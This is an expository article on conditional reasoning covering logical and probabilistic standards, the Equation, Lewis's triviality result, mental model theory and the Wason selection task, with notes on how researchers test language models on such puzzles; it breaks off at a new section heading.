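# How Language Models Reason with "If": A Comparison with the Psychology of Human Reasoning

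## What is conditional reasoning, and what counts as doing it well?

Conditional reasoning is reasoning with conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, then B". In the conditional "If she turns in the final paper, she will pass the class", the antecedent (A) is "she turns in the final paper" and the consequent (B) is "she will pass the class". Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people draw conclusions from conditionals, mostly with short verbal puzzles. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in and produce text, so researchers can now give them the same puzzles and compare their answers with people's.

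Comparing language models with people requires some idea of what a good answer is, and experts disagree about that. In her encyclopedia article *Indicative Conditionals* (2001, last revised 2025), Edgington describes the meaning of "if" as still highly controversial. The article concerns indicative conditionals, such as "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did". Counterfactuals, such as "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", are a separate topic, because a person can accept the indicative about Oswald and reject the counterfactual.

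### The four inferences

Suppose an instructor says that if a certain student turns in the final paper, she will pass the class. Someone then learns that she turned in the paper, that she didn't turn it in, that she passed, or that she didn't pass. Each of these four facts suggests a conclusion to consider.

| Inference | Further fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | She turned in the paper | She passed | Yes |
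| Modus tollens | She did not pass | She did not turn in the paper | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | She passed | She turned in the paper | No |
| Denying the antecedent | She did not turn in the paper | She did not pass | No |

An inference is valid when its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. Affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent are both invalid. Suppose an instructor tells a student, "If you write the paper, you will pass," and she skips the paper but passes because of her exams. The instructor's statement is still true, since the instructor said only that the paper would be enough. Yet affirming the consequent would lead us to conclude from her passing that she wrote the paper, and denying the antecedent would lead us to conclude from her skipping it that she failed.

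Modus tollens is valid but takes more work than modus ponens. The reasoner supposes that the student turned in the paper, concludes that she passed, sees that this contradicts the fact that she did not pass, and rejects the supposition.

### The material conditional

In classical logic "if" stands for the material conditional, whose truth depends on nothing except whether A is true and whether B is true.

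| A | B | If A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The table is less arbitrary than it looks. If someone says of a hidden figure, "If it's a square, it has four sides", they are right whether the figure is a square, a rectangle or a triangle. Those cases cover every row except the one where A is true and B is false. So this is the only table that works if the truth of a conditional depends only on the truth of its parts, as it does with "and" and "or".

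The problem is that the table makes a conditional true whenever A is false. Edgington gives the example "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock". If nobody touches the wire, the table makes this remark true, along with "If you touch that wire, you will hear Mozart". Most people would want to know whether the wire was live before calling the first remark true. A true consequent also makes the conditional true, whatever the antecedent is. Logicians call these results the paradoxes of the material conditional.

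There is still a serious argument for the truth table. Suppose we know only that at least one of two balls in a bag, x and y, is red. We can conclude that if x isn't red, y is. This follows immediately if "if" is the material conditional, but it is hard to explain on theories where a conditional with a false antecedent may be either true or false.

The philosopher Paul Grice attributed the oddities to how conversation works, not to the meaning of "if". In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that the apparent gap between logical symbols and everyday words is an illusion that arises because people overlook the conditions that govern conversation. On this view, someone who is sure that John is in the pub and says "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" has said something true but misleading, because they could have said something more informative. Edgington accepts that people mislead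 each other this way, but replies that the problem arises in what people believe, before anyone speaks. A person who thinks that John is in the pub may reasonably *disbelieve* that if he isn't in the pub, he's in the library.

### Conditional probability

To see her point, suppose Sue has applied for a job and there are 100 equally likely ways things could go. In 90 she gets no offer, in 9 she gets an offer and accepts it, and in 1 she gets an offer and declines it. How probable is "If Sue gets an offer, she will decline it"?

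One method is to set aside the 90 cases without an offer and look at the remaining 10. She declines in 1 of them, so the answer is 10%. This is the conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A): how probable B is on the supposition that A is true. Whenever A has some chance of being true,

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10.

The material conditional gives a much higher probability, 91%, because it is true in all 90 cases without an offer and in the 1 case where Sue declines. On this reading, someone who thinks Sue would almost certainly accept an offer would have to be highly confident that if she gets one, she will turn it down. The probability of the material conditional is never lower than P(B|A), and the two are equal only when A is certain or when A without B is impossible.

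In *Human Reasoning* (2024), Over and Evans describe a case where the material reading would be dangerous. Friends considering an investment ask themselves whether, if they invest, their money will be in honest hands. As evidence mounts that the scheme is a scam, they become less likely to invest. The antecedent becomes less probable, so the material conditional becomes *more* probable. But evidence of a scam should not make the friends more confident that their money will be in honest hands if they invest.

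"The Equation" is the hypothesis that people take the probability of "if A, then B" to be P(B|A). It is central to the new paradigm, the approach in which psychologists judge reasoning by degrees of belief instead of classical logic.

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally regard the material conditional as a very poor approximation to "if" in ordinary language. They object that much research on people and on models still uses it to decide which answers are correct. The material conditional does have able defenders, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson. This dispute does not affect the four inferences, because modus ponens and modus tollens are valid, and the other two invalid, on both the material and the probabilistic accounts. The choice of account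 matters a great deal, however, when the question is whether a conditional is itself true or probable.

### Three standards for an answer

Classical logic is the oldest standard researchers apply. The reasoner takes the premises as true and decides whether the conclusion must be true too. The answer is either yes or no, and it doesn't depend on how believable the premises are.

Most people are unsure of their premises most of the time, and coherence is a standard for reasoning under that uncertainty. Degrees of belief are coherent when they are consistent with the laws of probability. A person whose beliefs break those laws is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, give the example of Dr Adler, who has written a paper. Suppose the probability that she will submit it to a particular journal is 0.5,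 and the probability that the journal will accept it if she does is 0.8. Otherwise she will send it to a journal about which nothing is known. If the unknown journal is certain to reject the paper, the probability that it will be accepted somewhere is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the unknown journal is certain to accept it, the probability is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Only answers from 0.4 to 0.9 are coherent. In general, if P(B|A) is x and P(A) is y, modus ponens allows a probability for B between xy and 1 − y + xy.

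Validity has a looser probabilistic counterpart. A statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. An inference is probabilistically valid if, for any coherent probabilities, the uncertainty of its conclusion is no greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. With premises at 0.8 and 0.9, the uncertainties add up to 0.3, so a reasoner who accepts modus ponens must give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.7. Coherence is stricter in this case, because the formula above requires a probability between 0.72 and 0.82.

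Another kind of standard, which comes from Grice, is what a cooperative speaker would be taken to mean. He observed that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which people expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. Hearers use those expectations to infer more than the words state. In one of his examples, someone asks a friend how a mutual acquaintance is getting on at a bank, and the friend replies that the man likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". With those last words, the friend *said* only that the man had not been to prison, but *implied* that he might be dishonest.

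Conditionals carry implications too. In *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, Cariani and Rips discuss an example linguists have long used: "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars." If a child hears this offer and does not mow the lawn, does it follow that she will not get the five dollars?

By classical logic it does not. The inference is denying the antecedent, and her parent may hand over the money for some other reason. By the cooperative standard it does, since in an ordinary setting the parent would be taken to mean that mowing is the way to get the money. (Linguists call this conditional perfection: hearing "if" as "if and only if".)

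Coherence gives a range of probabilities for a conclusion instead of a yes or no, and Pfeifer and Kleiter (2006), in *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic*, worked out the limits for each of the four inferences. When both premises are certain, the conclusions of modus ponens and modus tollens are certain too, whereas for the two invalid forms any probability from 0 to 1 is coherent. Coherence therefore permits a child to be sure that she will get nothing, but does not require it. By classical logic she is making a mistake if she thinks this *follows* from the premises, while by the cooperative standard she is understanding her parent properly.

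The range narrows when the premises are uncertain. Suppose the child is 90% confident that she would get the money if she mowed, and 80% confident that she won't mow. Pfeifer and Kleiter's formula requires her confidence that she will get no money to lie between 2% and 82%. If she takes her parent to mean that she gets no money unless she mows, her confidence should be 82%, which is 80% for not mowing plus 2% for mowing and not being paid. An answer of 95% would be incoherent even on that reading.

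Suppose that just before the offer the parent had said, "If you tidy your room, I will give you five dollars." Mowing is no longer the only way to earn the money, so the cooperative reading changes. The classical verdict and the limits of 2% and 82% stay the same.

This is why it helps to distinguish "human-like", "logic-like" and "correct" reasoning. Reasoning is human-like if it gives the same pattern of answers that people give, which only an experiment on people can establish. It is logic-like if it depends only on the form of the sentences, regardless of their content or who says them. Whether it is correct depends on the standard used, so the standard needs to be stated. For example, given the promise "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you", a model might conclude that if the lawn isn't mown, there will be no payment. That inference could be human-like without being logic-like, and whether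 a test marked it correct would depend on the standard behind its answer key.

### How researchers test a language model

*A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues) describes large language models as deep neural networks, trained on a large body of text, that can generate human-like text. Researchers give a model a task in a prompt, which is the text it responds to. For example, Holliday and colleagues gave models the premises that if Alex finished a race then Chris did too, and that Chris did not finish. They asked whether one can infer that Alex did not finish, and used the system prompt, a standing instruction, to tell the model to answer only yes or no. They also wrote versions with nonsense words, such as "flugel", "blimmed" and "zargled", so that models could not rely on what they had learned about the world.

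The same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. A model generates text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and a setting called temperature governs how it chooses among them. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of model-written English and Czech, used a temperature of 0 for deterministic output and 1 for sampling from the model's original probabilities. At temperature 1, researchers have to ask each question repeatedly. Holliday and colleagues stopped once a model had given the same answer 10 times in a row (5 for the most expensive models), and otherwise asked 20 times. The result is a percentage of yes answers. It resembles the percentage of people who say yes in an experiment, but all the answers come from one model rather than from different participants.

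Models also differ in how they are trained. A base model is trained only to predict how a text continues, so it continues whatever text it gets. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to respond as an assistant. The two need different prompts. For example, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave its chat models instructions but gave its base model text that broke off in mid-sentence. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide to method, warns that the choice between a base model and one tuned on human feedback can change results fundamentally. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Some reasoning models run only at a fixed temperature, and some let the researcher choose how much effort they use. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) chose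 a medium level.

Researchers can also ask an ordinary instruction-tuned model to reason step by step before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. A few-shot prompt includes some worked examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none.

These choices can make a comparison with people unfair in either direction. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default. If people get instructions, the model should too, and if people can do the task without practice examples, a model at their level should be able to as well. She also advises against using well-known test items, because they probably appear many times in a model's training text, and the model may have memorized the answers.

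## Why did psychologists replace logic with probability as the standard?

The idea that logic sets the standard for thinking is very old. Aristotle noticed that some arguments are reliable because of their structure alone. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. In the 1850s George Boole gave logic explicit mathematical rules and presented them as the laws of thought. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that the development of children's thinking ends with the ability to reason in propositional logic, the branch that deals with "not", "and", "or" and "if". Oaksford and Chater recount in *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (2009) that early researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence shared this outlook and wrote programs that derived logical proofs.

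Psychologists built their experiments around the same idea. Until about 1990, according to Over and Evans, they usually told participants to assume that some premises were true and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. They marked the answers by classical logic. They normally excluded anyone trained in logic, because they thought people ought to be logical without training.

### What went wrong with logic

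By this standard people did badly. Given an abstract conditional such as "If the letter is A then the number is 4", nearly everyone accepts modus ponens, but only about 60% accept modus tollens, and many people accept the two invalid inferences. People may hear "if" as "if and only if", which would make those two inferences valid, but this doesn't explain why they reject modus tollens, which is valid on either reading. Intelligence doesn't neatly explain the pattern either, since people who score higher on intelligence tests reject the invalid inferences more often but also accept modus tollens less often.

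People's answers also depended on what they already believed. In experiments that Evans and others published in 1983, participants read that nothing addictive is inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and 71% agreed that some addictive things are therefore not cigarettes, which does not follow. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same invalid form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich.

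People do not always accept even modus ponens inferences. Evans and colleagues give the example "If the UK builds more nuclear power plants the environment will be safer". Many people who are told that the UK will build more plants deny that the environment will be safer. People also withdraw modus ponens conclusions when they learn of a further condition, which is called the suppression effect.

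One response was to keep logic as the standard and defend people's reasoning. In the 1970s, the psychologist Mary Henle argued that apparent errors came from misunderstanding the problem, and said she had never found one that was clearly due to faulty reasoning. The other response was to doubt the standard. Over and Evans point out that it was odd for psychologists to have such a standard at all, since nobody calls a person irrational for forgetting a long list of words.

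The doubt in the nuclear power example was reasonable. Classical logic guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, so a person who doubts the conditional has good reason to doubt the conclusion. The experimenter has asked them to set that doubt aside, which people rarely have a reason to do in ordinary life and which seems to take a special skill. In a 2010 experiment that Over and Evans describe, some participants were told to assume the premises, and only those of lower cognitive ability let their beliefs affect their answers. When other participants were asked only how strongly they believed the conclusion, belief affected people of all abilities to a similar degree.

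The logical definition of "if" also didn't match people's judgments. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason reported that people follow the truth table of the material conditional only when the antecedent is true, and tend to call the case irrelevant when it is false. Psychologists called this pattern the "defective" truth table, which implied that the fault lay with the participants rather than with the material conditional.

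### The Ramsey test

Philosophy already had an alternative. In 1929 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way of deciding whether to believe a conditional, and Robert Stalnaker extended it in 1968. In this procedure, called the Ramsey test, a person judges "if A, then B" by supposing that A is true, changing their other beliefs as little as possible while keeping them consistent, and then asking how strongly they believe B.

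*New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model* gives the example "If we spin the coin 100 times then we will get 100 heads", said of a coin known to be fair. If we do spin it 100 times, the probability of 100 heads is less than one in a million trillion trillion, so we should have almost no confidence in the conditional. We will probably never spin the coin that often, which would make the material conditional almost certain, but this should not affect our confidence in the quoted statement.

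If people use the Ramsey test, their confidence in a conditional should equal P(B|A), as the Equation says. The test also explains how they could arrive at P(B|A) without dividing one probability by another. This matters when a person is still deciding whether to do A. Someone can judge what will happen if they take a new job without first working out how likely they are to take it.

The Equation, however, only predicts the probability people assign to a conditional. The Ramsey test is a separate hypothesis about how they arrive at that probability, and someone could reach the same answer by counting cards instead.

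### A test with a pack of cards

Someone draws a card at random from a pack of 37 cards containing 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. How likely is it that if the card is yellow, it has a circle on it?

| What "if yellow, then circle" might mean | How to count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 1 circle among the 5 yellow cards | 1/5 = 0.20 |
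| Conjunction ("yellow and circle") | 1 yellow circle among all 37 cards | 1/37 ≈ 0.03 |
| Material conditional | every card except the 4 yellow diamonds | 33/37 ≈ 0.89 |

The three readings give such different answers that a person's reply is good evidence of which one they are using. In *Conditionals and conditional probability*, Evans, Handley and Over (2003) ran three experiments of this type, telling participants how often each of the four combinations occurred. The results ruled out the material conditional. Half of the participants used conditional probability, and most of the others used the conjunction.

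*The Meaning(s) of "If"* (Oberauer and Wilhelm, 2003) reported much the same result with larger groups. The imaginary packs had 2,000 cards, each with an A or a B in red or blue, and the conditional was "If a card has an A, then it is red". The researchers varied the number of red As separately from the proportion of As that were red. The last three columns of the table give the probability of the conditional for a single random card on each reading.

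| Red A | Blue A | Red B | Blue B | Conditional probability | Conjunction | Material conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 90 | 10 | 950 | 950 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In a study of 61 high school students and an internet survey that drew more than 2,000 people, participants' answers and the amounts they said they would bet on the conditional depended mainly on the proportion of As that were red. A larger number of red As also raised their estimates slightly. The material conditional predicts that it would lower them, because in these packs more red As came with more blue As.

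In the survey, 52% of participants gave the conditional exactly the same probability that they gave to red on the supposition that the card was an A. Another 10% matched their estimate for "red and A", and over a third matched neither exactly. The Equation therefore describes the most common answer, but not a universal one.

Participants had also just answered several questions about probabilities, including the conditional probability, which may have encouraged them to repeat that answer. Oberauer and Wilhelm therefore ran another survey that did not ask about probability. They asked 2,198 people whether the conditional, presented as a general rule about the cards, was true or false. When 90% of the As were red, 20% or 21% called it true, compared with 10% or 12% when half were red. The difference fits the probabilistic account if people call a conditional true once P(B|A) is close enough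 to 1 for them. But a large majority called the rule false for every pack, and a general rule with exceptions is also false in classical logic.

The Equation also has support outside card games. *The probability of causal conditionals*, by Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, reports three experiments that support it for conditionals about causes and for related counterfactuals. The Equation is less accurate when the antecedent is irrelevant to the consequent, since people then rate the conditional's probability below P(B|A) (the relevance effect).

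People who answer with the conjunction count the yellow circles correctly but compare them with the whole pack instead of the yellow cards. *People Like Logical Truth* describes developmental studies in which young children often treat "if" as "and" or as "if and only if", and conditional probability becomes the majority answer with age. Some researchers attribute the conjunctive answer to shallow processing. Evidence that adults of higher cognitive ability are more likely to follow the Equation fits this explanation, but it doesn't prove that everyone who gives the conjunctive answer started a Ramsey test and failed to finish it.

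### Conditionals that are neither true nor false

The Equation gives a conditional a probability, but it doesn't specify what truth value, if any, the conditional has when A is false. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, proposed an answer in the 1930s.

| A | B | If A, then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
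| false | true | void |
| false | false | void |

Suppose someone bets that if a card is yellow, it has a circle. They win if the card is a yellow circle and lose if it is a yellow diamond. If it is red, the bet is off and they get their money back. If the prize is one euro and one in five yellow cards has a circle, a fair price for the bet is 20 cents. For every five yellow cards, the bettor gains 80 cents once and loses 20 cents four times, which breaks even. The fair price in euros equals the probability of a circle given that the card is yellow, and the red cards don't affect it.

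Psychologists had been calling this pattern defective. Baratgin, Politzer and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Psychology of Uncertainty and Three-Valued Truth Tables* that participants who called the false-antecedent cases irrelevant were showing a consistent understanding of "if". They tested 58 Japanese students with pictures of colored chips and sentences such as "If the chip is round, then it is red". The students could answer "certainly true", "certainly false" or "neither true nor false". De Finetti's table was the most common result, though only a minority of students (37.9%) gave it. Another 22.4% gave the table for "and", 31% treated the sentence as some form of "if and only if", and only 3.4% gave the table for the material conditional.

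De Finetti's table also has an awkward case. "If the card is a yellow circle, then it is yellow" cannot be wrong, yet the table makes it void whenever the card is not a yellow circle. Over and Evans prefer a refinement called the Jeffrey table, which replaces "void" with the conditional probability. The yellow-circle conditional then has the value 1 in every case.

The refinement also fits the Equation exactly. In the pack of 37, "if yellow, then circle" has the value 1 for the one yellow circle, 0 for the four yellow diamonds and 1/5 for each of the 32 red cards. The average value is

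(1 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 32 × 1/5) / 37 = 7.4 / 37 = 1/5.

### Lewis's triviality result

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis published a proof that seems to rule out the Equation. In it, he treats a conditional as an ordinary statement that is true or false no matter which card comes up.

Suppose someone has drawn a card from the pack of 37 but has not yet looked at it. If they learn that it has a circle, they should become certain that if it is yellow, it has a circle. If they learn that it has a diamond, they should give the same conditional a probability of 0. There are 17 circles and 20 diamonds in the pack. The probability of an ordinary statement is the weighted average of its probabilities in the two cases, so before looking they should give the conditional a probability of

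17/37 × 1 + 20/37 × 0 = 17/37 ≈ 0.46.

But the Equation requires 1/5. 17/37 is the probability that the card has a circle, so supposing that it is yellow has made no difference. The same argument works with other examples. If conditionals were ordinary statements and the Equation held before and after people learned new facts, no antecedent could ever make its consequent more or less likely. This is why philosophers call it a triviality result.

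Defenders of the Equation reply that a conditional is not an ordinary statement. On de Finetti's approach, a red circle doesn't make "if yellow, then circle" true. In the Jeffrey table, the conditional's value for a red circle is 1/5 for someone who knows only what is in the pack, and 1 for someone who has learned that the card has a circle. The value depends on what the person knows as well as on the card, but Lewis's average treats it as a fixed fact about the card. So, as Over and Evans note, his proof does not apply to approaches that allow values besides true and false.

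Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain how conditionals combine, since ordinary statements can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". De Finetti had rules for this. Take the sentence "If the chip is round then it is red ..." His rules make this true of a round red chip, void for a chip that is neither round nor red, and false otherwise. When Baratgin and colleagues gave their Japanese participants this sentence, half of them gave exactly these answers. About a quarter gave the classical answers, in which a chip that is neither round nor red makes the sentence true.

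One can also accept Lewis's proof and keep the truth table. Timothy Williamson defends the material conditional while agreeing that people judge conditionals by supposing the antecedent. On his view, the Equation correctly describes people's judgments but not what "if" means. The card experiments can't settle what "if" means, because Williamson and his opponents both expect most people to answer 1/5. But they are evidence against the older assumption in psychology that people judge conditionals by the truth table.

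### Validity when the premises are uncertain

A standard for reasoning has to cover inferences as well as single sentences. Suppose someone is 90% sure that if Anne invests in a scheme, Carol will too, and 90% sure that Anne will invest. How sure should they be that Carol will invest?

As with Dr Adler's paper, the premises don't settle the answer, which also depends on what Carol would do if Anne stayed out. If Carol would certainly stay out too, the probability that she invests is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and if she would certainly invest, it is 0.81 + 0.1 = 0.91. A coherent answer must lie between the two.

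Under probabilistic validity alone, the conclusion's minimum probability is slightly lower, at 0.8, and there is no minimum when the premises are very doubtful. If the premises have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, their uncertainties add up to 1.7, which is above 1, so the conclusion can have any probability. Classical logic is similar, since someone who thinks the premises are false can reject the conclusion.

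Modus ponens and modus tollens pass the probabilistic test, but the paradoxes of the material conditional fail it. In the pack of 37 cards, "The card is not yellow" has a probability of 32/37 and an uncertainty of about 0.14. If the conditional is read as material, classical logic lets us infer "if yellow, then circle" from this premise. But by the Equation, "if yellow, then circle" has an uncertainty of 0.8, far more than the premise. Over and Evans cite experiments in which people's probability judgments show that they do not accept such inferences.

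This approach also answers the strongest argument for the truth table, the one about the two balls. If all we know is that at least one of them is red, it seems to follow that if x isn't red, y is. Over and Evans discuss a similar inference about a stolen jewel. Suppose strong evidence makes the police 95% sure that the butler took it. They must then be at least 95% sure that the butler or the cook took it. But they may have no suspicion of the cook and think that if the butler didn't take it, a burglar did. Inferring "if the butler didn't take it, the cook did" would then take them from a very probable premise to a very improbable conclusion, so the step from "or" to "if" is not probabilistically valid.

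The inference is a good one when the police suspect both servants equally, perhaps because everyone else in the house has an alibi. Similarly, in the example of the balls, we are certain that one of them is red without having any particular reason to think it is x. The argument for the truth table is persuasive because we imagine this kind of case, in which the conclusion is as certain as the premise.

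In a 2015 experiment, Evans and colleagues tested whether people meet the new standard. They asked 46 students for the probabilities of 48 conditionals about current affairs, along with their antecedents, their consequents and the negations of both. One group saw the sentences set out as arguments, and the other rated them separately. Conclusions were coherent 62% of the time in the first group and 51% in the second. However, the coherent range is often wide, so people would hit it fairly often by guessing. The first group did only about 9 percentage points better than guessing, and the second only about 2.

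Both groups did better than chance on modus ponens but worse than chance on modus tollens, partly because they underestimated the probability of negative statements. On average, they gave events a probability of 52% and the corresponding negations 39%, which add up to 91% instead of 100%. So people also make mistakes by the standards of probability, including on some of the same inferences they get wrong by the standards of logic.

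### Mental model theory

The main rival to the probabilistic account is mental model theory, which Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne applied to conditionals in 1991. According to this theory, people reason by imagining the possibilities in which the premises are true, rather than by applying rules of inference. They accept a conclusion if they cannot find a counterexample.

A person who hears "if A, then B" first pictures a single possibility, A together with B, and makes a mental note that there may be others. For modus ponens, they are given A and can read off B from this picture. Modus tollens is harder because the picture contains no case where B is false. To see that without B there is no A, the person has to fill in the remaining possibilities, not-A with B and not-A with not-B, and keep all three in mind, which takes effort and burdens memory.

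The theory can also explain the minority who answer with the conjunction, since they would be counting only the possibility they had pictured. It has trouble explaining the majority. People who have filled in all three possibilities should add up their probabilities and get the material conditional's answer of 33/37, but Oberauer and Wilhelm found hardly anyone who did this. Johnson-Laird and Byrne had also accepted the paradoxes of the material conditional as valid, arguing that they only seem wrong because the conclusion carries less information than the premise. Over and Evans reply, much as Edgington did to Grice, that people not only avoid stating such conclusions but also refuse to believe them. In a major revision that began in 2015, Johnson-Laird and others stopped treating the paradoxes as valid.

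Oberauer and Wilhelm suggested a smaller change to the theory. In their version, the listener uses the antecedent to identify which part of the world is under discussion, then builds a model of the consequent within it. "If the card is yellow, it has a circle" directs attention to the yellow cards, so the natural measure of how true it is would be the proportion of yellow cards that have circles. This produces the Equation while keeping the theory's account of inference. A person who doesn't restrict attention to the yellow cards will instead give the probability of the conjunction, which is the proportion of all cards that are yellow and have circles.

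There is a good case for combining the two approaches. *Towards a reconciliation of mental model theory and probabilistic theories of conditionals* (Geiger and Oberauer, 2010) argues that the evidence on how people interpret conditionals favors probability, while the evidence on how they reason from them favors mental models. The results on modus tollens support this view. The inference is probabilistically valid, so validity alone cannot explain why so many people reject it.

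Over and Evans suggest that belief change may explain this. Suppose we know that Arthur was going to catch a train from London to Edinburgh, and that by now it should be there or just short of it. We therefore believe that if he isn't in Edinburgh, he is in Scotland. Then we learn that he isn't in Scotland, because he missed the train in London. By modus tollens, we should conclude that he is in Edinburgh, which is impossible because Edinburgh is in Scotland. We give up the conditional instead. People may be wary of modus tollens because learning that B is false often casts doubt on "if A, then B". As Over and Evans acknowledge, psychologists have not yet explored whether this accounts for the results, whereas mental model theory already has an explanation.

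### Is it a new paradigm?

Even supporters of the new paradigm find it hard to define. Over and Evans admit that it is defined mostly negatively, by its move away from classical logic. Some supporters want a better standard, and Oaksford and Chater argue that probability theory should replace logic. Others, including Evans in a 2011 paper with Shira Elqayam, have argued that psychologists should concentrate on describing how people think and stop marking their answers right or wrong. These programs are different enough that a single name may not suit both.

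Probability replaced only part of the old logical standard. Probability theory treats certain truth and certain falsehood as probabilities of 1 and 0, and with those values probabilistic and classical validity classify the four conditional inferences the same way. Evans and colleagues therefore describe the new paradigm as an extension of the old one. The parts that were replaced are the material conditional, which the Equation contradicts, and the instruction to assume the premises, which researchers now often drop in favor of asking people what they believe.

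Researchers also disagree about how broadly the evidence supports the Equation. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* (2014) accepts that people follow it "in some circumstances", including tasks with cards, beliefs about causes, and bets. Over and Evans consider it strongly confirmed for any conditional that would make sense in conversation. Only about half of the participants followed it in the two card studies of 2003, so the more cautious description seems more accurate for abstract material.

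A deeper doubt is whether a theory of this kind explains reasoning at all. In a method called rational analysis, Oaksford and Chater specify a thinker's goals and environment, work out the best way to behave under those conditions, and compare this with what people do. If the match is poor, they refine the analysis. A critic could object that enough refinement would make almost any behavior look rational. Oaksford and Chater reply that logic and probability are rival explanations of the same data, so we should prefer the one that accounts for more of it with less adjustment.

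Oaksford and Chater say that rational analysis does not describe the mental processes behind an answer. They accept that people are generally poor at explicit probability problems, and compare this to vision, where cells in the retina may carry out elaborate mathematical operations, but that doesn't help anyone do the same mathematics on paper. Answers that fit probability theory well could therefore come from many different processes, possibly including mental models. Their best-known use of the method, from 1994, was on Wason's selection task, where they argued that the usual "wrong" answer is a sensible way to choose informative data.

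## Why do people choose the cards they do in Wason's selection task?

Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. An experimenter shows someone four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other" and asks which cards the person needs to turn over to find out whether the rule is true or false.

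Only a card with an A and no 2 would make the rule false, so the person needs to turn over the cards that might be like that.

| Visible side | Part of the rule | Could this card show that the rule is false? |
|---|---|---|
| A | antecedent (A) | Yes, if the other side is not a 2 |
| K | not-A | No |
| 2 | consequent (B) | No |
| 7 | not-B | Yes, if the other side is an A |

The logically correct choice is therefore A and 7. Turning over the 2 can't disprove the rule, though it is a tempting choice, because the rule doesn't say that *only* As have 2s on the back.

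Hardly anyone chooses the correct cards, A and 7. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites early results from Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in which 46% of participants chose A and 2, 33% chose only the A, and 4% chose A and 7. It also pools 34 versions of the task with 845 participants in all, of whom 89% chose the A, 62% the 2, 25% the 7 and 16% the K. *Optimal data selection*, a later review by Oaksford and Chater, estimates that at most 10% of university students reason analytically on the task.

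Lack of effort may explain some wrong choices, but many people still choose wrongly after a lot of help. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports such low accuracy among its first 625 human participants that another 360 were recruited and offered a 50p bonus for a correct answer. In a 1969 study, Wason led participants step by step toward the contradiction in their choices and finally turned over the not-B card to reveal an A, but only 42% gave the correct answer on the last attempt.

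Participants may also misread the rule. Someone who takes "one side" to mean the front of the card and "the other side" to mean the back needs to turn over only the A, which is what a third of the early participants did. Gebauer and Laming argued in 1997 that most of their participants chose logically, given how they understood the rule. However, Oaksford and Chater point out that performance did not improve when early researchers tried to remove this kind of misreading.

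### Confirmation bias and matching bias

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists can never prove a general law and should look for evidence that would refute it. People who choose A and 2 seem to do the opposite, since an A with a 2 on the back fits the rule. Psychologists called this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with a hypothesis.

But A and 2 are also the two items the rule mentions, and people might pick them for that reason alone, without thinking about evidence. Jonathan Evans called this matching bias. In 1973, he and J. S. Lynch separated the two explanations by putting negations into the rule.

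Under the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it does *not* have a 2 on the other," a card with an A and a 7 now fits, so someone seeking confirmation should choose A and 7. Someone who matches should still choose A and 2. Oaksford and Chater averaged the results of several experiments of this kind. The table gives the mean number of participants who chose each card, with the cards labelled as in this example.

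| Rule | A | K | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 2 | 19.7 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| If A, then not 2 | 21.0 | 2.7 | 14.8 | 4.7 |
| If not A, then not 2 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

The first two rows are almost the same. Adding "not" reverses what the 2 and the 7 mean for the rule, yet people still choose the 2. This makes their answer to the second rule logically correct, since an A with a 2 would refute it, so simple confirmation bias cannot explain their choices.

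Matching doesn't explain everything either. When the antecedent is negated, as in the third row, most people correctly switch from the A to the K. The bias mainly affects the choice between the two number cards, and it disappears when the cards use explicit negations, such as "not-2" instead of "7". This suggests that part of the difficulty is recognizing a 7 as a case of "not 2".

### Rules about what people must or may do

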